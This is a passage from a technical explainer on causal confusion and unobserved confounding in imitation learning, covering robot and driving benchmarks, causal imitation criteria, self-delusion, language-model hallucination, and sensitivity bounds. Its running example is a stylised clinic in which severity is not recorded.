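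The method almost surely never hides a real cause, given unlimited demonstrations and the paper's assumptions, one of which is that the expert doesn't react to the nuisance cue. In a pole-balancing task, it correctly hid a coloured square that showed the last action, and it did almost as well as covering the square by hand. In a task with a two-jointed arm, it beat plain cloning but did worse than covering the cue by hand, probably because the network had not fully separated the cue from the rest of the image. The method can't use old records unless someone happened to set the starting states at random.

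### Asking people what mattered

People giving demonstrations often know which cues are irrelevant. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands to the left of the cup. The robot may learn to reach for the spot beside the bowl, in which case it fails when someone removes the bowl.

In one method, people attach physical markers to the objects that matter and say what they are attending to while they demonstrate a task. A program blacks out everything else in each image, and the robot learns its policy from what remains. A second network then learns to extract the same features from complete images, so the robot needs no markers or instructions when it works alone.

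In one simulated test, the robot had to pick up a red block that was on the left or right of the table during training but could be anywhere in testing. CIVIL did better than the other methods tested, especially when the block was in the middle. In a study with real users, it also reduced the total time needed to teach the robot. But the method relies on people to name everything that matters. If they react to something without mentioning it, the program may black out a real cause.

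Eye movements can supply similar information without requiring people to explain their decisions. *GABRIL* (2025) trains a policy to attend to where the demonstrator looked. The paper notes that this method does not address the copycat problem, in which the misleading cue lies in the sequence of events rather than in one part of an image.

### Recent robots and cars

The problem persists in newer systems. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-armed robot on human demonstrations of four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key without opening the same one twice. It compared policies that received only the current images, a regular sample of past images, or a few key moments, such as when a drawer opened, chosen by a large vision-language model.

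| Task | Current images | Regular history | Key moments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drawer search | 11.1% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 65.0% |
| Mug replacement | 0.0% | 5.0% | 60.0% |
| Stacking puzzle | 6.5% | 21.0% | 56.0% |
| Average success | 14.4% | 12.8% | 53.6% |

History made success less likely in two of the four tasks, even though none of them can be done reliably without it. In the marshmallow task, the robot had to drop two handfuls into a bowl. With regular history, it sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

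Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to demonstrations that cover too few histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled demonstrators produce only a few of them. In a simulated task of entering a seven-digit password, the researchers trained the network to report how many buttons it had pressed, which is what it needed to remember. Its count became more accurate on new demonstrations. But when the robot acted for itself, the count's accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and success fell from 56% to 19%. The network may have been counting by something like elapsed time, which works only when every press goes smoothly.

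This makes it doubtful that removing the previous action is always the right remedy. Another method in the same comparison does nearly the opposite by training the policy to predict its past actions as well as future ones. It raised average success on the real robot from 12.8% to 31.8%. Most of the gain came in the mug and stacking tasks, where past movements show the robot's progress. Success stayed at zero in the drawer search, where the robot makes the same movement after finding an empty drawer as after failing to grasp the handle.

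Predicting more actions at a time also reduced the problem, without new demonstrations. Policies that predicted 50 future actions at a time kept track of the password much better than those that predicted 10. On the mug task, adding demonstrations at first made the policy with regular history worse, but with enough of them it caught up with the policy that used key moments. Each query to the vision-language model that picked out key moments took 3 to 5 seconds, and the model sometimes labeled an empty-handed drop as successful.

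*Workspace Models* (2026) still lists causal confusion and copycat behaviour among the obstacles to giving robots memory, and describes simply using history as infeasible with the amount of data robots usually have. The misleading cue can also be in the surroundings. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reports that a robot trained to pass a cube from one arm to the other performed much worse after a mild change of scene, because it had learned to rely on the surroundings as well as the cube.

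In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe driving models that "drive by inertia", continuing the car's present motion instead of responding to the scene. They tested VAD, a planner that turns camera images and the car's own motion into a path, by falsifying the speed it received. Its planned path was on average 0.61 metres from the recorded one with the correct speed, and 5.54 metres away with the speed set to zero. In a simulator where VAD controlled the car, its driving score fell from 44.35 to 14.63.

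Speed is a legitimate input, however. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers about 30 metres in the next 3 seconds unless it brakes or accelerates, so even a good planner would make errors if its speed input were set to zero. VAD's results on turns are better evidence, because the car's current motion predicts its path poorly there. Its average error on turns was 0.91 metres, but the overall figure hides this weakness because about 75% of the scenes in the dataset are straight driving. In one scene with a stopped vehicle ahead, VAD planned a path straight into it.

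Tang and colleagues built a planner with one branch that interprets the scene without the car's speed and another that uses it. The planner's error was 0.47 metres with the correct speed, but still rose to 4.08 metres when the speed was set to zero. In *Not All History Helps* (2026), the planner uses its own earlier plans selectively because they may no longer be reliable. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls causal confusion the most significant factor in how well such models drive when they control the car. Its method trains the planner mainly on what the perception system detects instead of on the human driver's path, and it did much better in simulation than pure imitation with the same network. Part of that gain may come from avoiding inconsistencies in the human driving.

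## What goes wrong when the record does not show why a decision was made

The brake light misled a clone because it was in the record, but a clone can also go wrong because the record leaves something out. In the clinic example, the doctors chose treatments by severity, which the log omits. The log shows only that 500 of the 1,000 patients received the strong treatment, and nothing in it helps predict which 500. A clone that matches the log perfectly therefore gives the strong treatment to half of all patients at random.

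| Severity (hidden from the copy) | Treatment | Patients | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Severe | Strong | 250 | 50 |
| Severe | Weak | 250 | 100 |
| Mild | Strong | 250 | 5 |
| Mild | Weak | 250 | 10 |
| All patients | | 1,000 | 165 |

Under the doctors, 129 patients died. The copy uses each treatment exactly as often as they did, but it gives the weak one to 250 severely ill patients instead of 50, and 165 patients die.

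A million rows would only make the estimate of 50% more precise, and testing on held-out rows would not reveal a better rule. Asking a doctor to label new patients, as in DAgger, would not help either, because the agent still could not see what the labels depended on.

Many systems take the most likely action instead of choosing at random, which makes the result here arbitrary. If the doctors had given the strong treatment to 501 patients, such a system would give it to everyone, and 110 out of 1,000 would die. If they had given it to 499, the system would give everyone the weak treatment, and 220 would die.

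### When a copy can still match the expert

Missing information is sometimes harmless, and *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) works out when. It calls an expert's performance imitable if the log determines a policy that produces the same distribution of outcomes as the expert, whatever the unrecorded details are. The log does not need to contain the outcomes, but someone has to supply a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects and includes unrecorded causes.

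Their test, the π-backdoor criterion, works on the diagram:

1. Delete the arrows that lead out of the action. Any path that still connects the action to the outcome runs through something other than the action's own effects, such as a shared cause.
2. Look for a set of recorded inputs, available before the action, that blocks all of these paths. Given those inputs, the expert's choice must carry no further information about the outcome in the reduced diagram.
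3. If such a set exists, copy the probability of each action given those inputs.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the performance can be imitated if and only if such a set exists. When experts act only on recorded inputs, those inputs together form such a set, so ordinary cloning is sound.

One example of this failure is a log of highway driving filmed by drones. The footage shows the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which drivers also watch. The tail light affects both how the driver accelerates and how well that acceleration turns out, and no recorded input blocks the path acceleration ← tail light → result.

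In a simplified version, every quantity is 0 or 1. The right action is 1 when the recorded situation and the light have the same value, and 0 otherwise. The driver always takes the right action and earns an average reward of 1. The light is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in every recorded situation, so the driver's actions look random in the log. The clone therefore acts at random and earns an average of 0.5.

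If drivers still react to the light but the light has no influence on the result, the diagram has no arrow from light to result, and the recorded speeds and positions pass the test. The clone still can't predict individual actions, but its wrong predictions don't make the result worse. Likewise, if the clinic's doctors had chosen whichever drug was nearer to hand, a random copy would lose no more patients than they did. If they chose by severity, the path treatment ← severity → death stays open and the record fails the test.

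An agent may also be able to infer the missing information from its causes. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who responds to car horns, when the log contains only video. An agent that can see in front, behind and to the side can work out when a horn would sound, and it matches the driver's average reward of 1. Without the side camera, every policy gets 0.5.

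Giving a clone an extra input can make it imitate the expert less accurately. Zhang and colleagues built a test in which the log also showed when a car in the left lane braked. That braking depended partly on the weather, which affected the reward but not the expert's speed. A clone that used only the front car's speed reproduced the expert's distribution of rewards almost exactly, with a total difference of 0.0018. When the clone also used the left car's braking, the difference was 0.2937, because the clone's speed then varied with the weather.

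A series of decisions needs a stricter test. In one of Kumor and colleagues' examples, the expert's first action matches a hidden coin toss, and the second follows a recorded quantity that depends on the same toss. The two influences of the toss cancel out, so the result is always good. A copy has to guess the first action, so the influences no longer cancel and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.5. An older criterion for series of actions does not detect this problem. Kumor and colleagues therefore start at the last decision and work backwards, assuming at each point that the copy makes all the later decisions. A decision that fails the test may still be harmless if later actions make it irrelevant to the outcome.

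Failing the test means the diagram alone can't guarantee a match, but the actual numbers sometimes can. Suppose the clinic knew from a trial that 11% of patients die if everyone gets the strong treatment and 22% if everyone gets the weak one. It could then match the doctors' 129 deaths by giving the strong treatment to about 83% of patients at random, though giving it to everyone would be better. When the outcome itself is unrecorded, Zhang and colleagues look for a recorded quantity through which the action has its whole effect on the outcome, and choose a policy that reproduces that quantity's distribution.

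All of this depends on the diagram being right, and a developer can't fully confirm that from the log. A developer who leaves out the arrow from severity to death will conclude that the clinic's log is safe to copy.

### What the expert saw and what nobody saw

Some influences missing from the record were also unknown to the expert. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes these from influences the expert knew about, using a version of the airline example that adds operating costs. The pricing staff know the season when they set their profit margin, but not the costs, which then push the actual fare up or down. The log records neither the season nor the costs. An agent should respond to the season as the staff did, but it should not imitate the effect of the costs, because that effect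 was not part of the staff's decision.

Shao and colleagues write the recorded action as

*a* = π_E(*s*, *u*) + *e*,

where π_E is the expert's policy, *s* the recorded situation, *u* what only the expert saw and *e* noise that nobody saw, with an average of zero.

The agent can use the history of earlier situations and actions as a proxy for *u*. If the staff have charged unusually high fares for several weeks, it is probably the holiday season. The agent can't recover *u* exactly, so it aims to learn the average of π_E(*s*, *u*) given the history.

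Cloning from the history does not give this average if the noise lasts for several steps. High costs that raised last week's fare probably persist this week, so the history helps predict the noise as well as the expert's intention, and a clone learns the sum of the two.

To separate them, Shao and colleagues use older history as an instrumental variable. They assume that noise becomes independent after *k* steps. The history up to *k* steps ago then affects the present situation but is unrelated to the present noise. The learned policy π must satisfy

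E[*a* − π(present history) | history up to *k* steps ago] = 0.

Averaged over all cases with the same older history, the noise cancels and only the intended action remains.

In an invented example, a pilot steers half a degree for every metre that a drone is off course. A gust that pushes the drone 1 metre further off course also adds 1 degree to the recorded steering, on top of the pilot's response. Deviations left over from before the gust vary as much as those caused by gusts, and independently of them. Comparing steering with total deviation in the log suggests that the pilot steers 1 degree per metre, twice the true figure. Comparing steering with the deviation from before the gust gives the correct figure, because a drone that was 1 metre further off course then is still 1 metre further off now, and its recorded steering is on average half a degree greater.

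The DML-IL algorithm first learns to predict recent histories from older ones. It then trains the policy on the predicted histories instead of the recorded ones, because the noise in the recorded histories is correlated with the recorded action.

Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL with 40 recorded runs of 500 steps in a simulated ticket market and in three simulated robot tasks. In the robot tasks, only the expert knew the target speed, and wind-like noise affected both the situation and the action. DML-IL came closest to the expert. In the ticket market, cloning did little better than acting at random, with or without the history. A method that removed the noise but ignored the season did better than cloning but worse than DML-IL. The history therefore helped only once the noise was controlled.

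DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, because older history is less informative about the present. When the noise lasted 20 steps in the ticket market, DML-IL did about as well as the method that ignored the season. The bound on its shortfall also includes a term for information about *u* that is missing from the history, and more data can't remove that term.

The method assumes that the noise simply adds to the action and that developers know *k* or an upper limit for it. Developers generally can't confirm *k* from the data. Shao and colleagues also warn that the method does not suit much of healthcare, where hidden influences typically do more than add a fixed amount.

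### Causal imitation in longer tasks

The graphical test becomes impractical in long tasks, because an episode of 1,000 steps has thousands of variables and the set of inputs grows at every step. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the test to a short window of steps and reuses the result throughout the episode. The paper proves that this is valid if confounding reaches back no further than the window and the causal structure is the same at every step.

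The tests used simulated robots walking through mazes. A hidden wind affected a four-legged "ant" and disturbed its compass, while hidden tremors affected a humanoid and disturbed its vibration sensor. The experts had access to the ant's true orientation or the humanoid's true velocity, but the learners did not. The causal methods ignored the disturbed sensor, and the ordinary ones used every recorded input.

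Tagor and colleagues combined the causal choice of inputs with cloning and with three methods that practise in the environment. One of these, SQIL, gives a reward of 1 for steps in the expert's record and 0 for the agent's own steps, then learns by reinforcement. Another, IQ-Learn, infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. The figures are the percentage of attempts that reached the goal:

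| Maze | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best ordinary method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Causal cloning fell behind the expert on the large ant maze because its errors compounded. The fourth causal method, which trains the policy against a network trained to distinguish it from the expert, dropped from 74.1% to 7.3% between the two ant mazes. The expert rarely succeeded on the hardest maze, so the differences there mean little.

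The ordinary methods got those zeros partly because the researchers changed the wind and tremors after training. Under the training conditions, ordinary methods did about as well as the causal ones, and sometimes better, because the disturbed sensor did help to predict the expert's actions. As with the brake light, tests under those conditions do not reveal the problem.

The learners also did not have the expert's knowledge of orientation or velocity. This breaks the condition for exact imitation, but the remaining inputs were good enough for them to imitate the expert approximately. The most successful methods need both practice in the task and a correct causal diagram.

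### Evidence that the agent wrote itself

An expert's past actions carry information about what the expert saw, but once an agent is in use, the history includes the agent's own past actions, which carry no such information.

In the clinic log, 450 of the 500 patients on the strong treatment were severely ill, so when a doctor chooses that treatment, the patient is 90% likely to be severely ill. If a cloned agent picks it at random, the chance is still 50%. Suppose the records also show which patients went on to intensive care. Training a model to continue such records doesn't teach it to treat its own prescription differently from a doctor's, so it would decide on intensive care as if someone had examined the patient and found a severe case.

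*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. Its smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box containing it. The log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not that the expert knew.

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the log records the choices of an expert who knows which box holds it. A model trained on the log gives probability 1/2 to opening box 1. If the model is predicting the expert and the expert opens box 1, it should predict a prize with probability 1. But if the model itself picks box 1, with no information about where the prize is, and adds that choice to the history, it again predicts a prize with probability 1, when the correct probability is 1/2.

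The difference follows from Bayes' rule. In the expert's world, the probability of a whole episode is P(θ) × P(*a* | θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*), where *a* is the box opened and *o* is what was inside. Dividing by the total over all values of θ gives the belief about θ after seeing an expert's episode:

P(θ | *a*, *o*) = P(θ) × P(*a* | θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*) / Σ over θ′ of P(θ′) × P(*a* | θ′) × P(*o* | θ′, *a*)

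When the agent chooses without knowing θ, the probability of its choice is the same for every θ. That probability replaces P(*a* | θ) and cancels from the top and bottom:

P(θ | do(*a*), *o*) = P(θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*) / Σ over θ′ of P(θ′) × P(*o* | θ′, *a*)

The agent can still learn from what happens after its action, but its choice of action is no longer evidence. Before the box is opened there is no observation *o*, so after the agent chooses box 1, its belief that the prize is there is (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1 under the expert's formula and 1/2 under the formula with do(*a*). If box 1 holds a frog, the formula with do(*a*) correctly puts the prize in box 2. The expert's formula gives 0/0 because the expert never found a frog, so the model's next action has no basis in the log.

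The correct formula depends on what causes what. If someone put the prize in whichever box the agent picked, the agent's choice would determine θ, and the agent would be right to expect a prize.

### How the error can grow

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best but picks it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

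Suppose an agent that copies this expert pulls arm 3 at random and wins nothing. Before the pull, the chance that arm 3 was the best was 20%. If the agent treats its own pull as an expert's, the new chance is

0.6 × 0.25 / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 33%.

If it treats the pull as an intervention, the chance is

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 7.7%.

The deluded agent becomes more confident in arm 3 after losing on it. If arm 3 were the best arm, an expert would be six times as likely to pull it, and a loss would be a third as likely. Each losing pull of arm 3 therefore doubles the odds that it is the best arm, relative to any other arm.

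In three simulated runs of 20 pulls, agents that made this mistake tended to repeat their earlier choices, and two of them settled mainly on a wrong arm. In three other runs with interventions, the agents tried more arms at first and later pulled mostly the best one. Six runs can only illustrate the pattern, but the calculation explains it.

### Training signals that prevent the delusion

Ortega and colleagues' remedy requires an expert who knows the hidden context and is available during training. Each episode works as follows:

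1. The developers draw a task at random and tell the expert, but not the agent, what θ is.
2. The agent gives a probability for each action, then picks one at random according to those probabilities and carries it out.
3. The expert names the action they would have taken at that point. The training penalty is −log of the probability the agent gave to that action. The expert's action then plays no further part in the episode.
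4. The task responds to the agent's action, and the agent is trained to predict the response.
5. The agent and the task continue from there.

The correction in step 3 is a counterfactual signal because it concerns an action nobody carried out. The response in step 4 is a factual signal. The training histories contain actions that the agent chose without knowing θ, so those actions do not help predict what the expert would do next. An agent that minimises the two penalties learns not to treat those actions as evidence about θ, but still learns from their results.

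The procedure resembles DAgger, but it corrects the bias caused by hidden context, which remains even if the agent predicts the expert's records perfectly. DAgger becomes less important as the agent gets better at predicting the expert.

A fixed log can't supply the counterfactual signal, because it doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had opened box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1. Another record that begins with box 2 can't fill the gap, since the prize may have been in a different place. Even a log with every possible sequence of events has this problem. Ortega and colleagues conclude that developers need assumptions about what the hidden context could be, but leave open how to build these into training.

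The delusion disappears if the context is visible in the input. Once the agent sees θ, its choice of action gives it no further information about θ, so P(*o* | θ, *a*) = P(*o* | θ, do(*a*)). If the clinic's form recorded severity, an agent could copy the doctors safely, without treating its own prescription as evidence of severity. Rich observations can have the same effect without an explicit label. For instance, the screen of a video game usually shows which game it is. In other tasks, the context becomes clear after a few steps, so the error matters only at the beginning.

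### When the teacher knows too much

Developers of language models now deliberately use a related arrangement called on-policy self-distillation. A model writes an answer, and a copy that is given extra information, such as a worked solution, computes probabilities for each word of it. The original model then learns to match those probabilities.

*PAST* (2026) proves that even a perfect teacher can teach a student nothing when the record omits what the teacher based its decisions on. The student has to write a string of *T* binary digits that are all the same. At first it chooses each digit at random, so with 10 digits it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. The teacher always succeeds because it knows one hidden digit and writes it every time. Nothing the student has written so far reveals that digit, so its best match to the teacher at every position is a 50–50 guess, which is what it was doing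 already.

Ordinary cloning would succeed here. In the teacher's strings, every digit after the first repeats the one before, so a clone would pick a first digit at random and stick to it. Treating its own first choice as evidence does no harm, because either digit is acceptable as long as the rest match. It can do harm in the prize-or-frog example, where the first choice doesn't affect where the prize is.

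Extra information does not always harm a student. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes robots that learn to reconstruct the information they lack from their own history. According to the review, information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. If the teacher has the worked answer, the student can learn to skip reasoning it needs when working alone. In experiments in *DOPD* (2026), giving extra information to only the teacher or only the student helped slightly at first, but performance later declined and the outputs became less varied.

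### Do language models invent facts because their authors knew them?

A language model learns largely by predicting text written by people who often knew things the model does not. The essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues that this makes cloned models miscalibrated, meaning that their stated confidence does not match how often they are right. For example, biographers usually write a person's date of birth only if they know it, and they state it without hedging. A model that has never seen the date may still learn that a date comes next. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, its probabilities are reasonable, but the sentence it writes will be confident and almost certainly wrong.

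*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports behaviour consistent with this. Models trained on biographies of invented people gave overconfident answers about people who were not in the training data. They were still less confident about these people than about those they had learned, so their confidence carried some information about what they had not learned. Training a model to copy text by better-informed writers does little to teach it to express that information.

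Changing the training text is a more direct test. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) examined supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model on example answers. Rewriting those answers to fit what the model already knew made it invent less. The largest gains came from checking whether the model could consistently recall each claim before including it. Simply letting the model write its own training answers did not help. The rewritten answers also led the model to state fewer facts and refuse more questions that it could have answered, so some of the improvement may come from saying less. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a gap between what the author knows and what the model knows contributes to the problem.

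Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also trace errors to a statistical limit. They show that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when used to judge whether statements are valid. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't judge dates it hasn't learned. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the analysis predicts that the model will invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays. This is partly compatible with the imitation account, since the original writers did know the dates. But Kalai and colleagues also describe a model answering 2 or 3 when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". Everything needed for that answer is in the question, so a writer's private knowledge can't explain the mistake.

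Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting uncertainty. If this is right, better-matched training text would not be enough to stop the guessing as long as developers optimise models for such tests.

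The strongest evidence against imitation as the main cause comes from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), which compared imitation with two other explanations, limited capacity and interference between similar facts. After learning that an invented city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that places with names like "Loc_fcfb42" are in Greece did not cause such mistakes, even with many new facts. Both kinds of name were new to the model, so if learning to state unknown facts were the main cause, the code names should have caused mistakes too. This points to interference instead. However, the experiment measured damage to facts the model already knew, while the imitation account is mainly about facts it never learned.

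After a model writes an invented fact, self-delusion could make the problem worse, because the model may treat its own sentence as if a knowledgeable author had written it. Two studies found something similar with reasoning errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes in long tasks when researchers put more errors into their earlier answers, and that making the models larger did not fix this. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that failed attempts in the input reduced performance by 10–20% across 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks.

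Neither study tests self-delusion directly. Cheng and colleagues found that outside feedback did not remove the effect, and that the errors in new attempts were similar in structure to those in the old ones. If the models had only been treating their own text as an expert's, feedback that the text was wrong should have removed the effect, so they were probably also copying the pattern of the failed attempts.

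## Treatments that look harmful because the sickest received them

A clone of the clinic's doctors makes no use of the deaths in the log. An agent that learns from outcomes does use them, and here they make its choices worse. Because the log omits severity, the agent has only two death rates to compare:

| Treatment | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong | 500 | 91 | 18.2% |
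| Weak | 500 | 38 | 7.6% |

The agent gives everyone the weak treatment. Out of 1,000 similar patients, 220 die, compared with 129 under the doctors and 165 under a clone that picks treatments at random. If everyone got the strong treatment, only 110 would die.

The death rates in the log are correct, but they describe different kinds of patients. Of those on the strong treatment, 90% were severely ill, compared with 10% of those on the weak one. Severity therefore confounds the comparison, and the formulas for seeing and setting an action give opposite rankings:

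| Treatment | Death rate when doctors chose it | Death rate if everyone got it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 18.2% | 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 11% |
| Weak | 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 7.6% | 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 22% |

da Costa Cunha and colleagues expect this pattern wherever experienced doctors keep aggressive treatment for patients who seem to be in serious trouble. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, mention a policy learned from hospital records that recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis.

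### Adding a column and adding rows

If the clinic adds a column for severity, the agent can compare patients who were equally sick. The strong treatment halves the death rate in both severity groups, so the agent gives it to everyone and 110 die. Analysts can now calculate the average effect of an action with the formula for setting it, using the recorded severity in place of the hidden confounder. Researchers call this back-door adjustment. It is valid if the record now accounts for everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if the treatment did not affect the added column.

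A larger log makes the agent more certain of the wrong answer without correcting it. The strong treatment actually lowers the death rate by 11 percentage points. With 1,000 patients, it appears to raise the rate by 10.6 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. With a million patients, the margin shrinks to about 0.13 points.

Adjusting for a rough measure of severity may not be enough either. Suppose the log includes a blood test that is positive in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Among patients with a positive test, 19.5% die on the strong treatment and 15.1% on the weak one. Among those with a negative test, the rates are 14.5% and 5.0%. Adjusting for the test reduces the apparent harm from 10.6 points to about 7, but the agent still chooses the weak treatment for everyone.

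### Why asthma seemed to protect against pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

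Good treatment made a dangerous condition look safe in the pneumonia data, the reverse of the clinic example, where severe illness made a good treatment look harmful. Suppose 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die with intensive care and 25% without it, while 11% of other patients die. A model that predicts 5% for asthmatics is accurate as long as hospitals keep giving them intensive care. If a hospital sends them home because of the prediction, 25% die. Testing the model on held-out records would not reveal the danger, because the asthmatics in those records also received intensive care.

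The project's most accurate models were neural networks. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. On one dataset, the neural networks scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

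Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight and change it. The researchers also knew ways to remove the pattern from a neural network, such as retraining it without that feature. They worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home.

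Caruana and colleagues went back to another of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features for each. Of these patients, 1,542 (10.86%) died. They trained models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---:|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs of features | 0.857 |

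An additive model calculates a patient's risk by adding separate terms, one for each feature. The last model in the table also has terms for ten pairs of features. Developers can graph every term, and in this test that transparency did not reduce accuracy compared with the other models.

The additive model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but a doctor can set that term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Removing a term leaves the average prediction unchanged, because each term averages zero over the training patients. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. Researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern.

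This kind of repair depends on someone noticing that the pattern is implausible. The log also contains little evidence for choosing a better value for the asthma term, because few asthmatics went without intensive care. Deleting the feature and retraining may only partly fix the problem, since related features such as wheezing can carry some of the same information. Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs show correlations and can change when developers add or remove features.

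### What the log can establish without severity

If nobody recorded severity, developers can at least calculate the best and worst results consistent with the clinic's log. Of the 500 patients who got the weak treatment, 38 died. The other 500 might all have survived on it, or all have died. So if everyone had got the weak treatment, between 38 and 538 would have died. The same calculation for the strong treatment gives a range of 91 to 591.

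These ranges cannot rank the two policies. The log is consistent with a world in which everyone who got the weak treatment would have survived the strong one, and everyone who got the strong treatment would have died on the weak one. The strong treatment is then better, with 91 deaths against 538. The log is equally consistent with the reverse, in which the weak treatment is better, with 38 deaths against 591. The same argument works for any log with two actions and a yes-or-no outcome. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) traces bounds of this kind to the economist Charles Manski in 1990 and also describes them as too wide to show that one action is superior.

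### Limiting the strength of the hidden factor

To get narrower ranges, developers have to assume something about how strongly the hidden factor influenced decisions. A sensitivity model expresses this as a number, Γ (gamma). In the version used by Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, learning the hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds of a treatment by at most Γ:

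1/Γ ≤ (odds given the record and the hidden factor) / (odds given the record alone) ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, the hidden factor made no difference to the decision. In the clinic, the odds of the strong treatment are 1 to 1 in the log, but 9 to 1 for a severe case and 1 to 9 for a mild one. The true value of Γ is therefore 9, though the developers cannot determine it from the log.

To estimate how many of the 1,000 patients would die if everyone got the strong treatment, an analyst uses the 500 who got it to represent them all. Without a hidden factor, each counts as 2 patients. With one, a patient should count for more if they were unlikely to get the treatment and less if they were likely to. Under the sensitivity model, each counts as between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ patients, which is 1.5 to 3 if Γ is 2. The worst case gives the 91 patients who died the highest weight while keeping the total at 1,000,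 which makes 91 × 3 = 273 deaths. The best case gives them the lowest weight, which makes 91 × 1.5, or about 137.

| Γ | Deaths, everyone strong | Deaths, everyone weak |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 182 | 76 |
| 2 | 137–273 | 57–114 |
| 3 | 121–364 | 51–152 |
| 9 | 101–546 | 42–380 |
| No limit | 91–591 | 38–538 |
| True number | 110 | 220 |

A developer who sets Γ to 2 would conclude that the weak treatment is certainly better, and both true numbers would lie outside the calculated ranges. The ranges start to overlap at a Γ of about 2.4. At the correct value of 9, they contain the true numbers but don't show which treatment is better.

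Hess and colleagues train an agent to choose the policy with the best worst case. In the clinic, that policy is to give the weak treatment at every value of Γ, so 220 patients die even if the developers guess Γ correctly. That is well below the guaranteed maximum of 380 deaths, but the guarantee is of little use to the patients.

Comparing each new policy with the doctors is safer here, because the log directly records the 129 deaths among their patients. Hess and colleagues also provide a version for finding improvements over an existing policy. With Γ at 9, neither treatment has a worst case below 129 deaths, so the clinic would leave the decisions to its doctors.

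### Choosing a limit for real decisions

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply the same sensitivity model to two American social programmes in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*. To choose Γ, they leave out one recorded feature at a time and measure how much the odds of taking part change. This assumes the hidden factor is about as influential as the recorded ones. The clinic's log has no recorded features to compare with, and in other logs the missing factor may be the most important one.

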